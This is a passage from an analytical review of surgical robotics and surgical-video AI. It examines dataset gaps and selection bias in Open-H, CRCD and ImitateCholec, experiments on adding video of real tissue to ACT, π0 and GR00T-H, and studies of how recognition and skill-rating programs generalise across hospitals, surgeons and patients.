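Every contributor to Open-H fills in a standard description of its data. The fields the team names include the type of robot, the collection method, the operator's skill level, and the variety of camera positions, surroundings and lighting. None of the named fields covers the patient's age, sex, body size, disease, earlier operations or outcome. The full template has more fields, and contributors could add these patient details, but the team does not list them among what users most need to know.

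Without those details, nobody can compute results by subgroup, even for a policy trained and tested entirely on this data. Their absence may also affect what a policy can learn. The Open-H team observes that a surgeon's next move in a real operation depends on the patient's history and the surgeon's own preferences, as well as what is in view. Foster and colleagues' favourable results require a policy to match the surgeon exactly, and it could not do so without the history.

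Ex vivo recordings cannot include most complications, such as bleeding from a badly placed clip or a bile leak the following week. Patient recordings could provide this information if someone linked each video to the hospital's notes. Open-H contains early labels for about 205 of its clinical hours, but they name only the phase or gesture of the operation. A program trained on a smaller, hand-labelled set produced most of them. On held-out gallbladder video, it identified the phase correctly about 65% of the time and the gesture 56%. The team says that labels for tissue contact and for types of failure are still to come.

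Information about surgeons is better. JIGSAWS gives each participant's practice hours and a skill score from a trained observer. CRCD is more detailed, giving the number and difficulty of each surgeon's earlier procedures and their hours of robotic training. A researcher could at least use these records to check whether a policy had copied the habits of the least practised operators. Contributors to Open-H are asked for the skill level of the operators in each dataset, which separates an expert surgeon from a machine-learning researcher but does not link a particular movement to a particular surgeon.

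### Why the data look like this

Manufacturers often block access to motion data, so the datasets that include it have depended on their cooperation. Intuitive Surgical took part in JIGSAWS, and the da Vinci's own software interface supplied the kinematics. CMR Surgical donated the Versius data, which MedTech Spectrum's *CMR Surgical Advances Physical AI to Support the Future of Robotic Surgery* describes as close to 500 hours of anonymised data. Groups without such an arrangement mostly use the dVRK, which Oh and colleagues describe as hard to set up for work inside a body cavity.

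Privacy rules and ethics approval further restrict recordings of patients. Removing details that could identify a patient may also remove the traits needed to count subgroups. For example, age, weight and a rare diagnosis together might identify one person at a small hospital. Research teams could instead keep broad categories, such as age bands, and still protect patients.

The difficulty of recording demonstrations explains much of what else limits the data. Recording one ImitateCholec specimen could take several hours, so it made sense to collect hundreds of demonstrations from each. The groups behind Open-H mostly had to build their own hardware and software to adapt clinical robots for research. Parts of the recorded motion are also invalid for training, because a surgeon can press a pedal, called a clutch, to reposition the hand controls without moving the instruments.

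Video alone is easier to obtain. *Extended KAFR* describes Cholec80, a widely used public collection of 80 gallbladder removals performed on patients by 13 surgeons at one hospital in Strasbourg. Cholec80 has no kinematics, so software would have to estimate the movements, as it did for the training sets that Chen and colleagues built from public video. They used da Vinci recordings for needle pick-up and ImitateCholec video for the gallbladder cut, so their gallbladder data also leaves out the abnormal anatomy discarded from ImitateCholec.

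### How collection selects cases

Hansen and colleagues reported the selection in ImitateCholec, but selection in other datasets is harder to find. It can happen at any stage, from choosing patients to publishing the files.

Selection of patients can bias a dataset before the operation begins, because someone has to ask for consent or an ethics board has to waive it. If staff rarely asked emergency patients, who tend to have the most inflamed gallbladders, the dataset would lean towards planned operations on healthier tissue. Outsiders cannot estimate this effect in Open-H because the team does not report how many patients or hospitals declined, and it lists CMR Surgical, not any hospital, as the source of the Versius recordings.

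Equipment failures also affect which data survive. In CRCD, damage during compression destroyed all three videos from the least experienced surgeon and two of the three from another. The three surgeons with at least 1,000 procedures performed 9 of the 21 operations (43%) but account for 9 of the 16 surviving videos (56%). The damage had nothing to do with skill, but with only seven surgeons, chance losses are enough to skew the sample. The loss of pedal recordings was less random. The device that logged the pedals sometimes shut down when a high current went through the instrument tip, so the record of when surgeons applied current was most likely to fail when the current was high.

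The review that follows removes failed attempts. Hansen and colleagues checked that each demonstration showed a complete and correctly executed task. This is sensible for training, since a robot should not learn to copy a botched clip, but it also excludes errors that nobody recovered from. Open-H also consists mostly of successes, according to its team. Two of its 119 datasets have "failure" in their names. One is ten minutes recorded on a simulator, and the other is 299 attempts to hold back tissue on a bench model.

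Researchers can select difficult procedures for a dataset as well as easy ones. Oh and colleagues deliberately chose one nearly ideal procedure and one difficult one from the CRCD videos when outlining the liver and gallbladder. Two videos are too few to represent much, but the same approach would work at a larger scale.

### Audits so far

Two systematic reviews describe the data used across the wider field, though mostly for programs that assess surgeons. *Technical skill assessment in minimally invasive surgery using artificial intelligence* covers 50 studies, of which 46 used data from a single centre, 21 used JIGSAWS, and 28 used private datasets that no one else can inspect. *Systematic review of machine learning applications using nonoptical motion tracking in surgery* found 72 experiments that used basic bench tasks and 18 that used animals, cadavers or patients. Only 14 experiments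 had 25 or more participants, who in such studies are the people operating.

*TriQuery* gives a count of the actions in CholecT45, a collection of 45 gallbladder surgery videos labelled with 100 combinations of instrument, action and target. The two most common combinations make up nearly half of the labels. The 89 rarest together make up 14.6%, or about 0.16% each on average. These percentages correspond to the shares ρᵢ in the earlier formula, but they are for rare actions, and a rare kind of patient may appear across all of those actions.

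No one appears to have published a comparable audit of public surgical datasets by patients' sex, body size or severity of disease. Geographic origin is easier to trace. The four smaller datasets in the table all come from two American universities, Johns Hopkins and the University of Illinois Chicago. The institutions behind Open-H are in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, with none in Africa or South America. That fits the concern that poorer regions contribute little data, but a laboratory's location does not establish where the Versius patients live.

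### What counting cannot settle

An audit can only identify the gaps worth testing and measure their size, because a gap in the data may or may not make a policy worse. A robot trained on a dataset with no women in it could still learn to pick up a needle, if the needle and the surface under it look the same in everyone. Wrong motion labels could still produce a poor policy even if the dataset included plenty of inflamed gallbladders.

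Before CRCD, Oh and colleagues trained a program to outline the liver and gallbladder in images of a single pig liver. It struggled on other livers and when heat changed the colour of the tissue. Lack of variety in the training data is a likely cause, but the dataset was also about 35 times smaller than the one that replaced it, and the instruments in it never acted on the tissue. Any of these could explain the program's poor performance, and finding out which did would require training sets that differ in only one respect.

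## Controlled experiments that change the training data

Chen and colleagues built training sets of this kind. They trained policies on phantom demonstrations alone, which failed on most of the real tissue. They also trained a matching version of each policy on the same demonstrations plus video of surgery on real tissue, so the two versions differ only in the added video.

### Adding video of real tissue

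The experiment tested three policies on both the gallbladder cut and the needle pick-up. ACT had no earlier training on robots. The other two, π0 and GR00T-H, are vision-language-action models. π0 is a general-purpose model that had already been trained on recordings of many non-surgical robots, and the Open-H team had trained GR00T-H on surgical recordings.

For the cutting task, each policy learned either from 700 phantom demonstrations alone or from those plus 700 video clips of pig gallbladders from ImitateCholec. For the needle task, each policy learned from 500 demonstrations on a practice pad, with or without 500 clips of da Vinci instruments picking up needles. Every policy then made 20 attempts in each test setting. The testers ran all the policies with the tissue in one position before moving it for the next round, so every policy faced the same positions. An attempt failed if it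 took more than 40 seconds or if a tester stopped it because the robot seemed likely to damage the tissue.

The results for the cut, as successes in 20 attempts, were:

| Policy | Training data | Phantom | Ordinary gallbladder, ex vivo | Abnormal gallbladder, ex vivo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | phantom only | 16 | 3 | 3 |
| ACT | phantom and video | 17 | 14 | 10 |
| π0 | phantom only | 10 | 0 | 2 |
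| π0 | phantom and video | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| GR00T-H | phantom only | 16 | 4 | 5 |
| GR00T-H | phantom and video | 14 | 11 | 10 |

Across the three policies, the video raised success by 41.7 percentage points on ordinary gallbladders and by 23.3 points on abnormal ones. Success on the original phantom task also rose, by 3.3 points.

In the needle task, adding video to the training data raised success by 29.2 points on pig liver and gallbladder and by 14.2 points on chicken breast with artificial blood, but lowered it by 1.7 points on the practice pad. These averages cover six pairs of policies, three without and three with the needle's position and direction given at the start of the attempt. That information alone added 10.8 points on pig tissue, which suggests that many failures came from reaching for the wrong place. Policies given this information still did better on tissue when their training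 included video.

Adding 500 clips also doubles the number of recordings, which might explain the gain. The policies trained on 1,000 pad demonstrations rule this out for the needle task, since the extra pad data brought no improvement on tissue. When ACT's pad demonstrations increased from 500 to 1,000, its successes rose from 17 to 19 in 20 on the pad but fell from 1 to 0 on pig tissue. When half of its 1,000 recordings were video, ACT succeeded 10 times in 20 on pig tissue, and the three policies together succeeded 25 times in 60. Chen and colleagues did not train a policy on 1,400 phantom demonstrations of the cut, so the evidence against this explanation for the cutting task comes from the needle task.

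The added video of the cut closely resembled the test, since it showed the same kind of organ and was recorded at the same university on the same model of robot. The cutting result therefore shows how much a policy gains from training on the kind of tissue it will operate on. It is weaker evidence that video of another hospital's patients would help as much. The needle results also suggest that similarity matters, because the gain was about twice as large on pig organs, which looked like the video, as on chicken breast, which did not.

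### Motion labels with large errors

Video does not record the robot's motion data, so a program had to estimate the motion. The program draws a three-dimensional model of the instrument over each frame and adjusts the model's position until the drawing matches the image, while penalising sudden changes in movement. It then corrects its depth estimates with a formula fitted to simulated images. The estimates still had the position errors of 6 to 10 millimetres given earlier, and orientation errors of about 4 to 7 degrees.

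Such rough labels probably helped partly because these policies learn changes in position, and a constant error cancels out of a change. If the estimate is always 9 millimetres too deep, the program records a movement from 40 to 42 millimetres as one from 49 to 51, but the label is still 2 millimetres. The same error would teach a policy that outputs absolute positions to cut too deep. Errors that vary from frame to frame do not cancel, and the average error does not measure their size. ImitateCholec includes true kinematics, but Chen and colleagues do not report a policy trained on the same clips with the true labels. That comparison would have shown how much the estimated labels reduced performance.

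They gave the video less weight than the phantom demonstrations. With L for the average error, as before, training minimised

L = L(phantom) + 0.5 × L(video)

Each training step used equal numbers of examples from the two sources, but each video example had a weight of 0.5 relative to one from the other source, so the video carried a third of the total weight. The team chose 0.5 from five candidates by comparing errors on held-out recordings. *Open-H-Embodiment* warns that this kind of error is a poor predictor of success on the robot, so another weight might have worked better.

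The phantom demonstrations also included images from a camera on the instrument, which the video clips lacked. A policy could have used the missing view to tell tissue from phantom, a misleading cue like the camera angle that the robot in Xing and colleagues' experiment used to tell one task from another. Chen and colleagues hid the instrument camera's view in a quarter of the phantom examples, which weakens that cue but does not remove it.

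To test whether the policies needed motion labels, the team trained another version for the needle task on the same video clips, with every movement label set to zero. On pig tissue and chicken breast combined, the policy trained without video succeeded in 17 of 120 attempts, the one with zeroed labels in 20, and the one with estimated labels in 37. Chen and colleagues conclude that seeing more varied tissue does not by itself explain the improvement. But the zeros are also labels, and training on them teaches the policy to give the same fixed output whenever the image shows tissue. The control therefore shows that rough labels work better than wrong ones, but it doesn't show how much a policy could learn from video if training set no target for the movement.

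### The wrong tube and the abnormal gallbladder

From watching the trials, Chen and colleagues report that the policies approached the wrong tube less often after the team added video to the training data, but they give no counts. The video-trained policies still failed in 28 of 60 attempts on ordinary gallbladders, and it is unclear how many of those failures involved the wrong tube.

The results on abnormal gallbladders are the closest these experiments come to a count by subgroup. Policies trained only on the phantom did about equally badly on ordinary and abnormal tissue, with 7 and 10 successes in 60. Policies also trained on video succeeded 32 times on ordinary tissue and 24 times on abnormal tissue. The theory of rare cases predicts a gap in this direction, because the clips showed the duct on the left and ImitateCholec's creators had discarded abnormal specimens. However, a difference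 of 8 successes in 60 could easily be chance. It could also come from partial dissection, which affected some of the abnormal gallbladders and could make the cut harder whichever side the duct is on. A separate count for gallbladders with the duct on the other side would show whether the policies were relying on its position.

Success on abnormal gallbladders more than doubled, even though the training video showed none. Much of what the policies learned from ordinary tissue must have carried over, perhaps including how to judge depth against a wet surface.

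### Surgical training before the final task

A developer could also train a policy on many surgical tasks first, then adapt it to the intended one. Developers can measure the benefit with the SutureBot benchmark, which accompanies the dataset of the same name. The robot must pick up a needle, drive it through both sides of a wound in a silicone pad, pull it through and tie a knot.

Haworth and colleagues compared ACT, trained only on SutureBot, with three large models that had learned from other robots: π0, an early version of GR00T, and OpenVLA. ACT completed 3 of 10 sutures without help, and the larger models completed none. The Open-H team then trained a later version, GR00T-N1.6, further on 601 hours of recordings from real surgical robots to make GR00T-H. GR00T-H, GR00T-N1.6 and ACT all received their final training on SutureBot, so comparing GR00T-H with GR00T-N1.6 isolates the effect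 of the surgical recordings fairly well.

GR00T-H completed 5 of 20 sutures. GR00T-N1.6, ACT and a fourth policy, LingBot-VA, completed none. Most of the difference arose when the robot drove the needle through the pad. After that step, GR00T-H was still succeeding in 12 of 20 attempts, compared with 4 for GR00T-N1.6, 4 for ACT and 1 for LingBot-VA. Against any one other policy, 5 successes to 0 is borderline evidence, since two equally good policies would differ by that much in about one comparison in 20. The counts after the needle-driving step make a real advantage more likely. The comparison with LingBot-VA is weaker because that policy was trained on only 50 hours of surgical recordings and tested in a separate session.

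ACT's result had fallen from 3 in 10 to 0 in 20 on the same benchmark. The Open-H team attributes this to worn instruments, whose cables moved the tips differently, and to replacement wrist cameras with slightly different optics. The team infers that GR00T-H's varied training made it more tolerant of such changes, which is plausible because its training recordings came from many individual robots. But nobody tested GR00T-H before the instruments wore, so any loss in its own performance is unknown. A direct test would run both policies with new and worn instruments on the same day.

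The team also tested the policies with less final training data. With two hours of SutureBot demonstrations, a third of the full set, GR00T-H and ACT both averaged about 47% across the three main tasks, and GR00T-N1.6 averaged 20%. With all six hours, GR00T-H reached 73%, ACT about 50% and GR00T-N1.6 37%. GR00T-H therefore outperformed ACT only with the full set. *Open-H-Embodiment* nevertheless presents GR00T-H's two-hour result as a gain in data efficiency, comparing it with ACT's six-hour result. Each figure comes from 30 attempts, so GR00T-H's lead over ACT with the full set amounts to seven attempts.

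GR00T-H's earlier surgical training had already included SutureBot recordings, so cutting the final training set to two hours did not limit the model to two hours of experience with the task. A hospital with two hours of demonstrations of a new procedure would be worse off, because the model would have no earlier training on that procedure.

### Other wounds, lighting and instruments

The Open-H team next changed the wound to a shape absent from the training data and replaced the endoscope's light with an external lamp. GR00T-H averaged 54% across the three tasks, compared with 30% for GR00T-N1.6 and 5% for ACT. GR00T-H's lead over GR00T-N1.6 was largest in driving and extracting the needle (42.5% versus 5%) and small in knot tying (50% versus 45%).

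The main text says these scores come from 10 attempts at each task, but the figure caption says 20. The caption is probably correct, because a score of 42.5% fits 17 successes out of 40, which is possible if driving and extracting the needle were scored separately in 20 attempts. With 10 attempts scored the same way, it would require 8.5 successes out of 20.

Because the wound and the lighting changed together, the result cannot show which of them caused the trouble. Haworth and colleagues had changed one thing at a time. Adding up their counts for the four steps of a suture, with 10 attempts at each, gives these successes out of 40:

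| Change from the training conditions | ACT | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 21 |
| Five other wound types | 18 | 19 |
| Darker light from the side | 19 | 7 |
| Different instruments | 13 | 9 |

π0 did almost as well on the new wounds as on the familiar one, but it lost two thirds of its successes when the light changed. ACT suffered from every change and still did better than π0 in poor light. The broad robot training behind π0 may have helped it recognise new shapes while giving it little experience of surgical lighting. With 10 attempts per step, only the larger drops are reliable.

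Haworth and colleagues also measured how far the needle entered from its target, which a success rate does not measure. Without instructions about where to put the stitch, ACT drove the needle through both sides of the wound in 10 of 10 attempts, but its entry point was on average 3.2 millimetres from the target. For π0 the average error was 3.9 millimetres. Both policies had copied the position the demonstrators usually chose. When the researchers marked the intended entry and exit points on the image, the average error fell to 1.3 millimetres for ACT and 1.0 for π0, without any new demonstrations.

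### Suture following with fewer demonstrations and other cameras

In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data and the cameras for a simpler job. When a surgeon closes a long wound, an assistant grasps the thread after each stitch and pulls it out of the way. The team taught this to a low-cost robot arm with 160 demonstrations on a silicone pad, all with the same person controlling the arm. They trained two policies from scratch, ACT and Diffusion Policy, and adapted two that already had broad training, π0 and the smaller SmolVLA. Each version made 20 attempts to grasp a thread.

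With the full dataset, success ranged from 50% for ACT to 75% for π0. π0 had already reached 65% with 64 demonstrations and gained little afterwards, while the other three models generally needed more demonstrations. Extra demonstrations reduced the number of attempts in which the arm wandered or never started. They reduced depth errors much less, and these still caused 20% to 35% of attempts to fail with the full dataset. Wang and colleagues suggest that the cameras captured too little information to judge the distance to a thin thread. If so, more recordings from the same cameras would not help.

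The camera tests support this explanation. The team trained new versions with only one of the two cameras. Without the side camera, depth errors rose to between 40% and 65% of attempts. Without the camera on the arm, gripper misses to the left or right rose to between 30% and 45%. Some errors that seem to come from gaps in the demonstrations may therefore come from the robot's limited view, and endoscopic surgery leaves fewer places to put a second camera.

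All 160 demonstrations took place on a blue surgical drape. The testers then removed the drape, exposing the table and the clutter around the pad, but kept the same thread, pad and task. ACT's success rate fell from 50% to 10%, and Diffusion Policy's from 65% to 10%. Most of ACT's failures were now errors in depth, which suggests that it had been estimating distance partly from the drape. Diffusion Policy made no coherent attempt in 90% of trials. The success rates of SmolVLA and π0 each fell by 25 percentage points, to 40% and 50% respectively.

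This comparison is clearer evidence for broad pretraining than Haworth and colleagues' lighting test, but π0 is also about 70 times the size of ACT, which may have contributed to the result. Wang and colleagues did not train any policy on demonstrations with varied backgrounds, which might have protected the smaller policies against background changes with little extra effort.

π0 then assisted a surgeon sewing a silicone pad. It handled 23 of 25 stitches (92%), compared with 75% in the stricter test, because the surgeon could move the thread a few millimetres towards the gripper. The two failures interrupted the surgeon's work. A person who compensates for small errors can make a mediocre policy useful, but the higher success rate then measures their combined performance and is little evidence of how well the policy works alone.

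### Synthetic data

Simulators and video generators could in principle supply cases that nobody has recorded. In *Surgical WAM*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a policy using 10,000 demonstrations with motion labels, all from a simulator of the dVRK. They trained one version on these demonstrations alone. A second version had first learned to predict the next images in surgical video without motion labels.

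Adding the unlabelled video raised average success over four simulated tasks from 63.5% to 77.8%, with 100 attempts at each task. It helped least with picking up a needle, which the policy could already do (96% to 99%), and most with moving a block using two arms (42% to 64%). This procedure ignores the movements while the policy learns from video, so it avoids the false targets in Chen and colleagues' zero-label control. The two results suggest that unlabelled video can help when training does not assign it a movement.

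The gain from video pretraining depends on when training stops. In one comparison, after 80,000 steps of training on the labelled demonstrations, the policy pretrained on video succeeded in 86% of attempts and the policy without video in 65.5%. With more training, the policy without video improved to 79% at 160,000 steps, while the pretrained policy fell to 34% at 120,000 steps and recovered only to 56.5%. Their best results therefore differ by 7 points instead of about 20, although the pretrained policy reached its best in half as many steps on the demonstrations. Bao and colleagues attribute its later decline to overfitting, meaning that the policy fitted its demonstrations too closely.

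The experiment trained and tested both versions in the same simulator, so it does not test whether synthetic demonstrations prepare a robot for real tissue. Bao and colleagues report a similar trend on JIGSAWS recordings from a real robot but give no figures. They also describe earlier work in which one program generated surgical video, another estimated the movements in it, and a policy learned from the result. They say researchers commonly judge such systems by comparing predictions with recordings rather than by having a policy carry out the task.

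The Open-H team built a generator that could produce this kind of synthetic data. It takes one image and a list of movements and produces video of what those movements would do. The generated video matched held-out recordings closely for bench exercises but less closely for real tissue. The team measured this by comparing pixels, which doesn't show whether the instrument is in the right place or the tissue responds realistically. A policy trained on generated video could learn such errors as real tissue behavior.

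The generator also inherits Open-H's shortage of recorded failures, and *Open-H-Embodiment* cites earlier work finding that such recordings are critical for training these models. A generator trained on few examples of a surgical clip slipping off or a vessel tearing has little basis for producing realistic ones. Synthetic data can vary the original recordings, for instance by changing the lighting or the starting position, but it is least reliable for the rare events that a developer would most want to add.

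### The case for broad surgical training

Advocates of broad training argue that a large enough mixture of surgical recordings would shrink the problem, because each new hospital or procedure would differ less from the policy's training data. GR00T-H is the best evidence for this. Besides its results on the suture pad, it outperformed GR00T-N1.6 on two other makes of robot, the Versius and the MIRA. The MIRA result is especially relevant because the published list of GR00T-H's surgical training data includes no recordings from that robot, and its final training used only 22 minutes of them. In Chen and colleagues' needle task, GR00T-H trained on pad demonstrations alone succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts on pig tissue, compared with 1 for ACT and 2 for π0.

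GR00T-H's advantage could have come from closely related data rather than from breadth. About 40% of its surgical training came from Johns Hopkins University, where the suturing tests also took place, and the recordings included the test task itself. Haworth and colleagues found no benefit from surgical recordings of a different task. They gave π0 extra training on 20,000 demonstrations, mostly of gallbladder removal, before its final training on sutures. It then succeeded in 13 of 40 steps, compared with 21 without the extra training. To separate the effects of breadth and similarity, researchers would have to retrain GR00T-H without any recordings from the laboratory that tests it.

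Adapting a broadly trained policy on a narrow dataset could bring back training-data bias. In the gallbladder experiment, GR00T-H's surgical training had included the pig gallbladder recordings, with their true kinematics. Yet after final training on the phantom alone, it made the cut on ordinary gallbladders in only 4 of 20 attempts. Adding video from the same source to the final training, with rougher labels, raised this to 11. The phantom demonstrations may have overwritten much of what GR00T-H had learned about real tissue.

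GR00T-H's most demanding test was on pork belly with the skin on. The Open-H team divided a complete suture into 29 steps and tried each one 10 times, with an average success rate of 64%. The robot always picked up the needle and completed the three main knot-tying steps, but it opened the wound in only 4 of 10 attempts. The two thread-cutting steps succeeded in 2 of 10 and 3 of 10 attempts. If those two cuts were independent, both would succeed in about 6% of sutures, before counting errors in the other 27 steps. The team tested no other policy on this task, so the result doesn't show how much GR00T-H's training data helped.

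Most tasks in these experiments last seconds or a few minutes, and the numbers of attempts are small. ACT's 14 successes in 20 attempts on ordinary gallbladders are consistent with a true success rate between about 46% and 88%. The experiments on animal tissue come from one group of collaborators at Johns Hopkins and NVIDIA, and no other laboratory has yet published a replication. None of the robots worked on a patient or a live animal. GR00T-H cannot detect torn tissue, a broken instrument or a patient who moves, and its tests on pork belly from a supplier rarely required it to.

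## Studies of surgical video across hospitals, surgeons and patients

The policies in those experiments operated on phantoms and animal tissue, but programs that interpret surgical video have a much longer record with human patients. One study covers 1,243 operations. These programs do part of what a policy has to do. Before cutting the cystic duct, for example, a robot must locate its instruments, tell the duct from the artery, and judge whether the operation has reached the right stage.

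Some systems use a separate program to recognise the stage of the operation. The program in *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* (2026) did this with 92.8% accuracy on Cholec80, the public collection of gallbladder videos from Strasbourg, but reached only 61.9% on the finer steps of robotic prostate removal. *The Advances in Computer Vision That Are Enabling More Autonomous Actions* (2022) notes that clipping the artery looks much like clipping the duct, and that unusual anatomy makes the two harder to tell apart. A policy such as ACT converts images directly into movements, but it depends on the same kind of images. If a recognition program fails at a new hospital because the images look different, a policy trained on the same recordings may well fail there too.

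### Moving a program to another hospital

The most common test is phase recognition, in which a program labels each second of a video with a phase of the operation, such as dissection or clipping. The program's accuracy is the share of its labels that match human annotators' labels.

*Impact of data on generalization of AI for surgical intelligence applications* (Bar, Neimark and colleagues, 2020) used videos of 1,243 gallbladder removals by more than 50 surgeons at six medical centres. A program trained on 745 of the videos labelled 91.7% of the test footage correctly, and its accuracy was largely consistent across surgeons. However, the team divided the videos at random, so most of the surgeons they compared had probably supplied training videos too. The result is therefore weaker evidence of how accurate the program would be for surgeons who were not in the training data.

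One centre had supplied 1,002 of the videos. When Bar and colleagues excluded it and trained the program on 95 videos from the other centres, accuracy was 89.6% on new operations from those centres and 79.2% on operations from the excluded one. Further training on 50 of the excluded centre's videos raised accuracy there to 88%, and training on 200 raised it to 90%. The team links the low initial accuracy to the small training set, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the same program, trained on the same 95 videos, was 10 points more accurate at the centres that supplied them. The excluded centre's operations weren't simply harder either, since the program trained on all the data did about as well there as elsewhere.

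In *Artificial intelligence for phase recognition in complex laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, Golany, Aides and colleagues (2022) repeated this kind of test for every hospital in their data. Their 371 videos of gallbladder removals came from four Israeli hospitals and the Cholec80 dataset. Leaving a hospital out of training lowered accuracy on its videos by 2 to 7 percentage points, with the largest drop from 86% to 79%. Part of each drop may come from having fewer training videos.

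Public videos alone may not be enough to train a program for a new hospital. In *Inter-hospital transferability of AI*, Renz-Kiefel, Lünse and colleagues (2025) used 104 public videos of gallbladder removals from three centres and 21 recordings of their own. Programs trained only on the local recordings reached about 79.7% accuracy. Those trained only on the public ones did significantly worse on the local operations, despite having about five times as many videos. Training on both gave the best results. As in the needle experiment with extra pad demonstrations, the training data's similarity to the test data mattered more than its quantity.

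Some of the loss may come from the labels, because hospitals and research groups do not all divide an operation into the same phases. Bar and colleagues split one of Cholec80's phases in two and merged parts of others. A program can therefore recognise what is happening and still score badly because local annotators mark the start of a phase at a different moment.

Accuracy doesn't always fall much when a program is tested at other hospitals. *CPKD* (2025) describes a phase recognition program for endoscopic submucosal dissection, in which a doctor cuts a growth out of the lining of the gut through a flexible endoscope. The program's accuracy was 88.9% on its own test set and 87.9% on 95 videos from two other centres, where doctors used some different tools. The Jaccard index, a stricter measure that compares the overlap between the predicted and true phases with their combined length, fell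 further, from 82.6% to 77.1%.

### Cameras, instruments and operations

Hospitals differ in several ways at once, so these comparisons cannot show what caused a drop in performance. Kitaguchi, Fujino and colleagues (2022) changed one condition at a time in *Limited generalizability of single deep neural network for surgical instrument segmentation*. They trained a program to outline instruments in still images, using 4,074 images from 85 bowel operations. The operations were all filmed with one manufacturer's camera system, and the images included three types of instrument.

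The table gives two scores, each from 0 to 1. For the detection score, an outline is correct only if it closely matches the hand-drawn one. The overlap score is the area the two outlines share divided by the total area they cover.

| Change from the training conditions | Detection score | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.941 | 0.887 |
| Two other camera systems | 0.866 | 0.671 |
| Forceps with slightly different tips | 0.772 | 0.676 |
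| Stomach, gallbladder and liver operations | 0.588 | 0.395 |

The instruments in the last row were the same three types as in training. Only the operation and the tissue behind them had changed, yet the detection score fell to 0.468 in gallbladder surgery. The program had apparently learned to recognise instruments partly by their usual surroundings, much as the thread-grasping policies depended on a blue drape. The tests were small, with three videos for the new forceps and five for gallbladder surgery, and newer programs with broader training may perform better. Kitaguchi and colleagues had also removed blurred and misty images, which a robot would have to handle.

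A more recent review, *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2026), reports that programs that mark where it is safe to dissect around the gallbladder also did worse outside the centre that developed them. The review warns against splitting a dataset into training and test sets frame by frame. Two frames a second apart are almost identical, so a program can score well on a test frame because it was trained on the frame next to it.

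### Deciding when it is safe to clip

A robot that removes gallbladders must detect when to stop dissecting and apply the first clip. Surgeons judge this by a standard called the critical view of safety. Before clipping, they should clear the fat and fibrous tissue around the duct and artery, free the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver, and see exactly two structures entering the gallbladder.

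The largest test of programs that judge this view is a competition run by the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES). Alapatt, Eckhoff and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge*. The competition used 1,000 videos from 54 institutions in 24 countries. Each video covered the 90 seconds before the surgeon placed the first clip, and three experts rated each one. Thirteen teams trained programs on 700 videos, and the organisers tested them on the other 300.

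To measure robustness, the organisers scored each program separately on subsets of the test videos, grouped by country, camera maker, imaging technique, type of surgery (robotic or conventional keyhole) and the experts' confidence. They discarded the lowest tenth of the subset scores and took the worst that remained. The best entry improved on an earlier method by 17% in relative terms. Discarding the lowest scores keeps a few odd videos from deciding the result, but it may exclude the group for which the program works worst.

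The competition also provides little evidence of how programs perform in countries new to them, because training videos came from 23 of the 24 countries and at most one country in the test was unfamiliar. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026) argues that data from many hospitals are not an external test if researchers pool the data before splitting them at random. Alapatt and colleagues also excluded operations in which the surgeon changed plan because continuing was unsafe, for example by converting to open surgery. Those are cases in which a robot would most need to recognise that it should stop.

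In *When accuracy hides risk*, Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026) used the same videos to study disputed cases, in which the three experts as a panel found the view insufficient but one of them approved it. Of the 495 insufficient training videos, 135 (27%) were disputed. An automatic check's threshold is usually chosen so that it wrongly approves no more than, say, 10% of insufficient videos on average. With that threshold, the check wrongly approved 8 of the 39 disputed test videos (21%), a higher error rate that overall accuracy hides.

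Better recognition would not necessarily help. Among insufficient videos, a program that reproduces expert opinion well gives its highest scores to those that some experts would approve. If the threshold allows a fixed overall error rate, the errors are then concentrated in these disputed videos. Xiang and colleagues prove that this concentration does not decrease, and can increase, as the program becomes more accurate, provided that each panel is like a random draw from a larger pool of experts. Eleven programs they compared showed the expected trend, but it was too weak to be conclusive.

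The proposed remedy is a stricter threshold that limits wrong approvals separately among disputed videos and within groups of countries and camera makers. It cut wrong approvals to 2 of 39, but it also cut the share of sufficient videos approved in time from 35% to 10%. About half of its approvals were still of insufficient views. A robot that waited for this check's approval would ask for help in most operations, including those where it could have continued safely.

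### Skill ratings that misjudge some surgeons

Programs also rate how well surgeons operate, and a developer with thousands of hospital recordings might use one to pick demonstrations for training a policy. Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues (2023) examined such a program, SAIS, in *Human visual explanations mitigate bias in AI-based assessment of surgeon skills*. SAIS rates 5- to 30-second clips of suturing as low or high skill. The clips came from the step of robotic prostate removal in which the surgeon sews the bladder to the urethra.

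Trained raters who did not know the surgeon's experience supplied the reference ratings. They judged needle handling by how often the surgeon had to regrasp the needle, and needle driving by how smoothly the needle went through the tissue. The team trained SAIS on clips from the University of Southern California (USC), then tested it on other USC clips and on clips from hospitals in Houston and Gronau, Germany.

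Kiyasseh and colleagues call a wrongly low rating underskilling and a wrongly high one overskilling. To measure underskilling, they calculated, for each group of surgeons, the share of clips rated low by SAIS that the raters had also rated low. They treated a difference between groups as bias against the group with the lower share. For overskilling, they made the same calculation with the high ratings.

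SAIS's low ratings of needle driving at USC were right about 85% of the time for surgeons with up to 100 robotic operations and 75% of the time for more experienced surgeons. In Houston, low ratings were right more often for the more experienced surgeons (80%) than for the less experienced ones (57%). The Houston clips came from only five surgeons, so one or two of them could account for much of that gap.

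The measure itself can also produce a gap. Suppose a program rates 80% of clips correctly, regardless of the skill shown or the surgeon. In a group where half the clips are low-skill, 80% of its low ratings will be right. In a group where only 30% are low-skill, that figure drops to 63%, because there are more high-skill clips to misjudge. Kiyasseh and colleagues balanced low- and high-skill clips overall, but that does not guarantee a balance within each group. They also retrained SAIS with equal numbers of clips from each skill level and experience group, and the bias persisted. This makes uneven training data a less likely cause, but the measure could still produce a gap.

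TWIX (training with explanations) is a proposed remedy in which human experts mark the frames that matter for the rating. SAIS then learns to predict those frames as well as the skill level, which should make it less likely to rely on irrelevant parts of the clip. For needle driving at USC, TWIX improved the results for the worst-off groups by up to 32%. The gains were less reliable elsewhere. When surgeons were grouped by the size of the patient's prostate, the improvement was 19% at USC but 1% in Gronau, and some results in Houston got worse.

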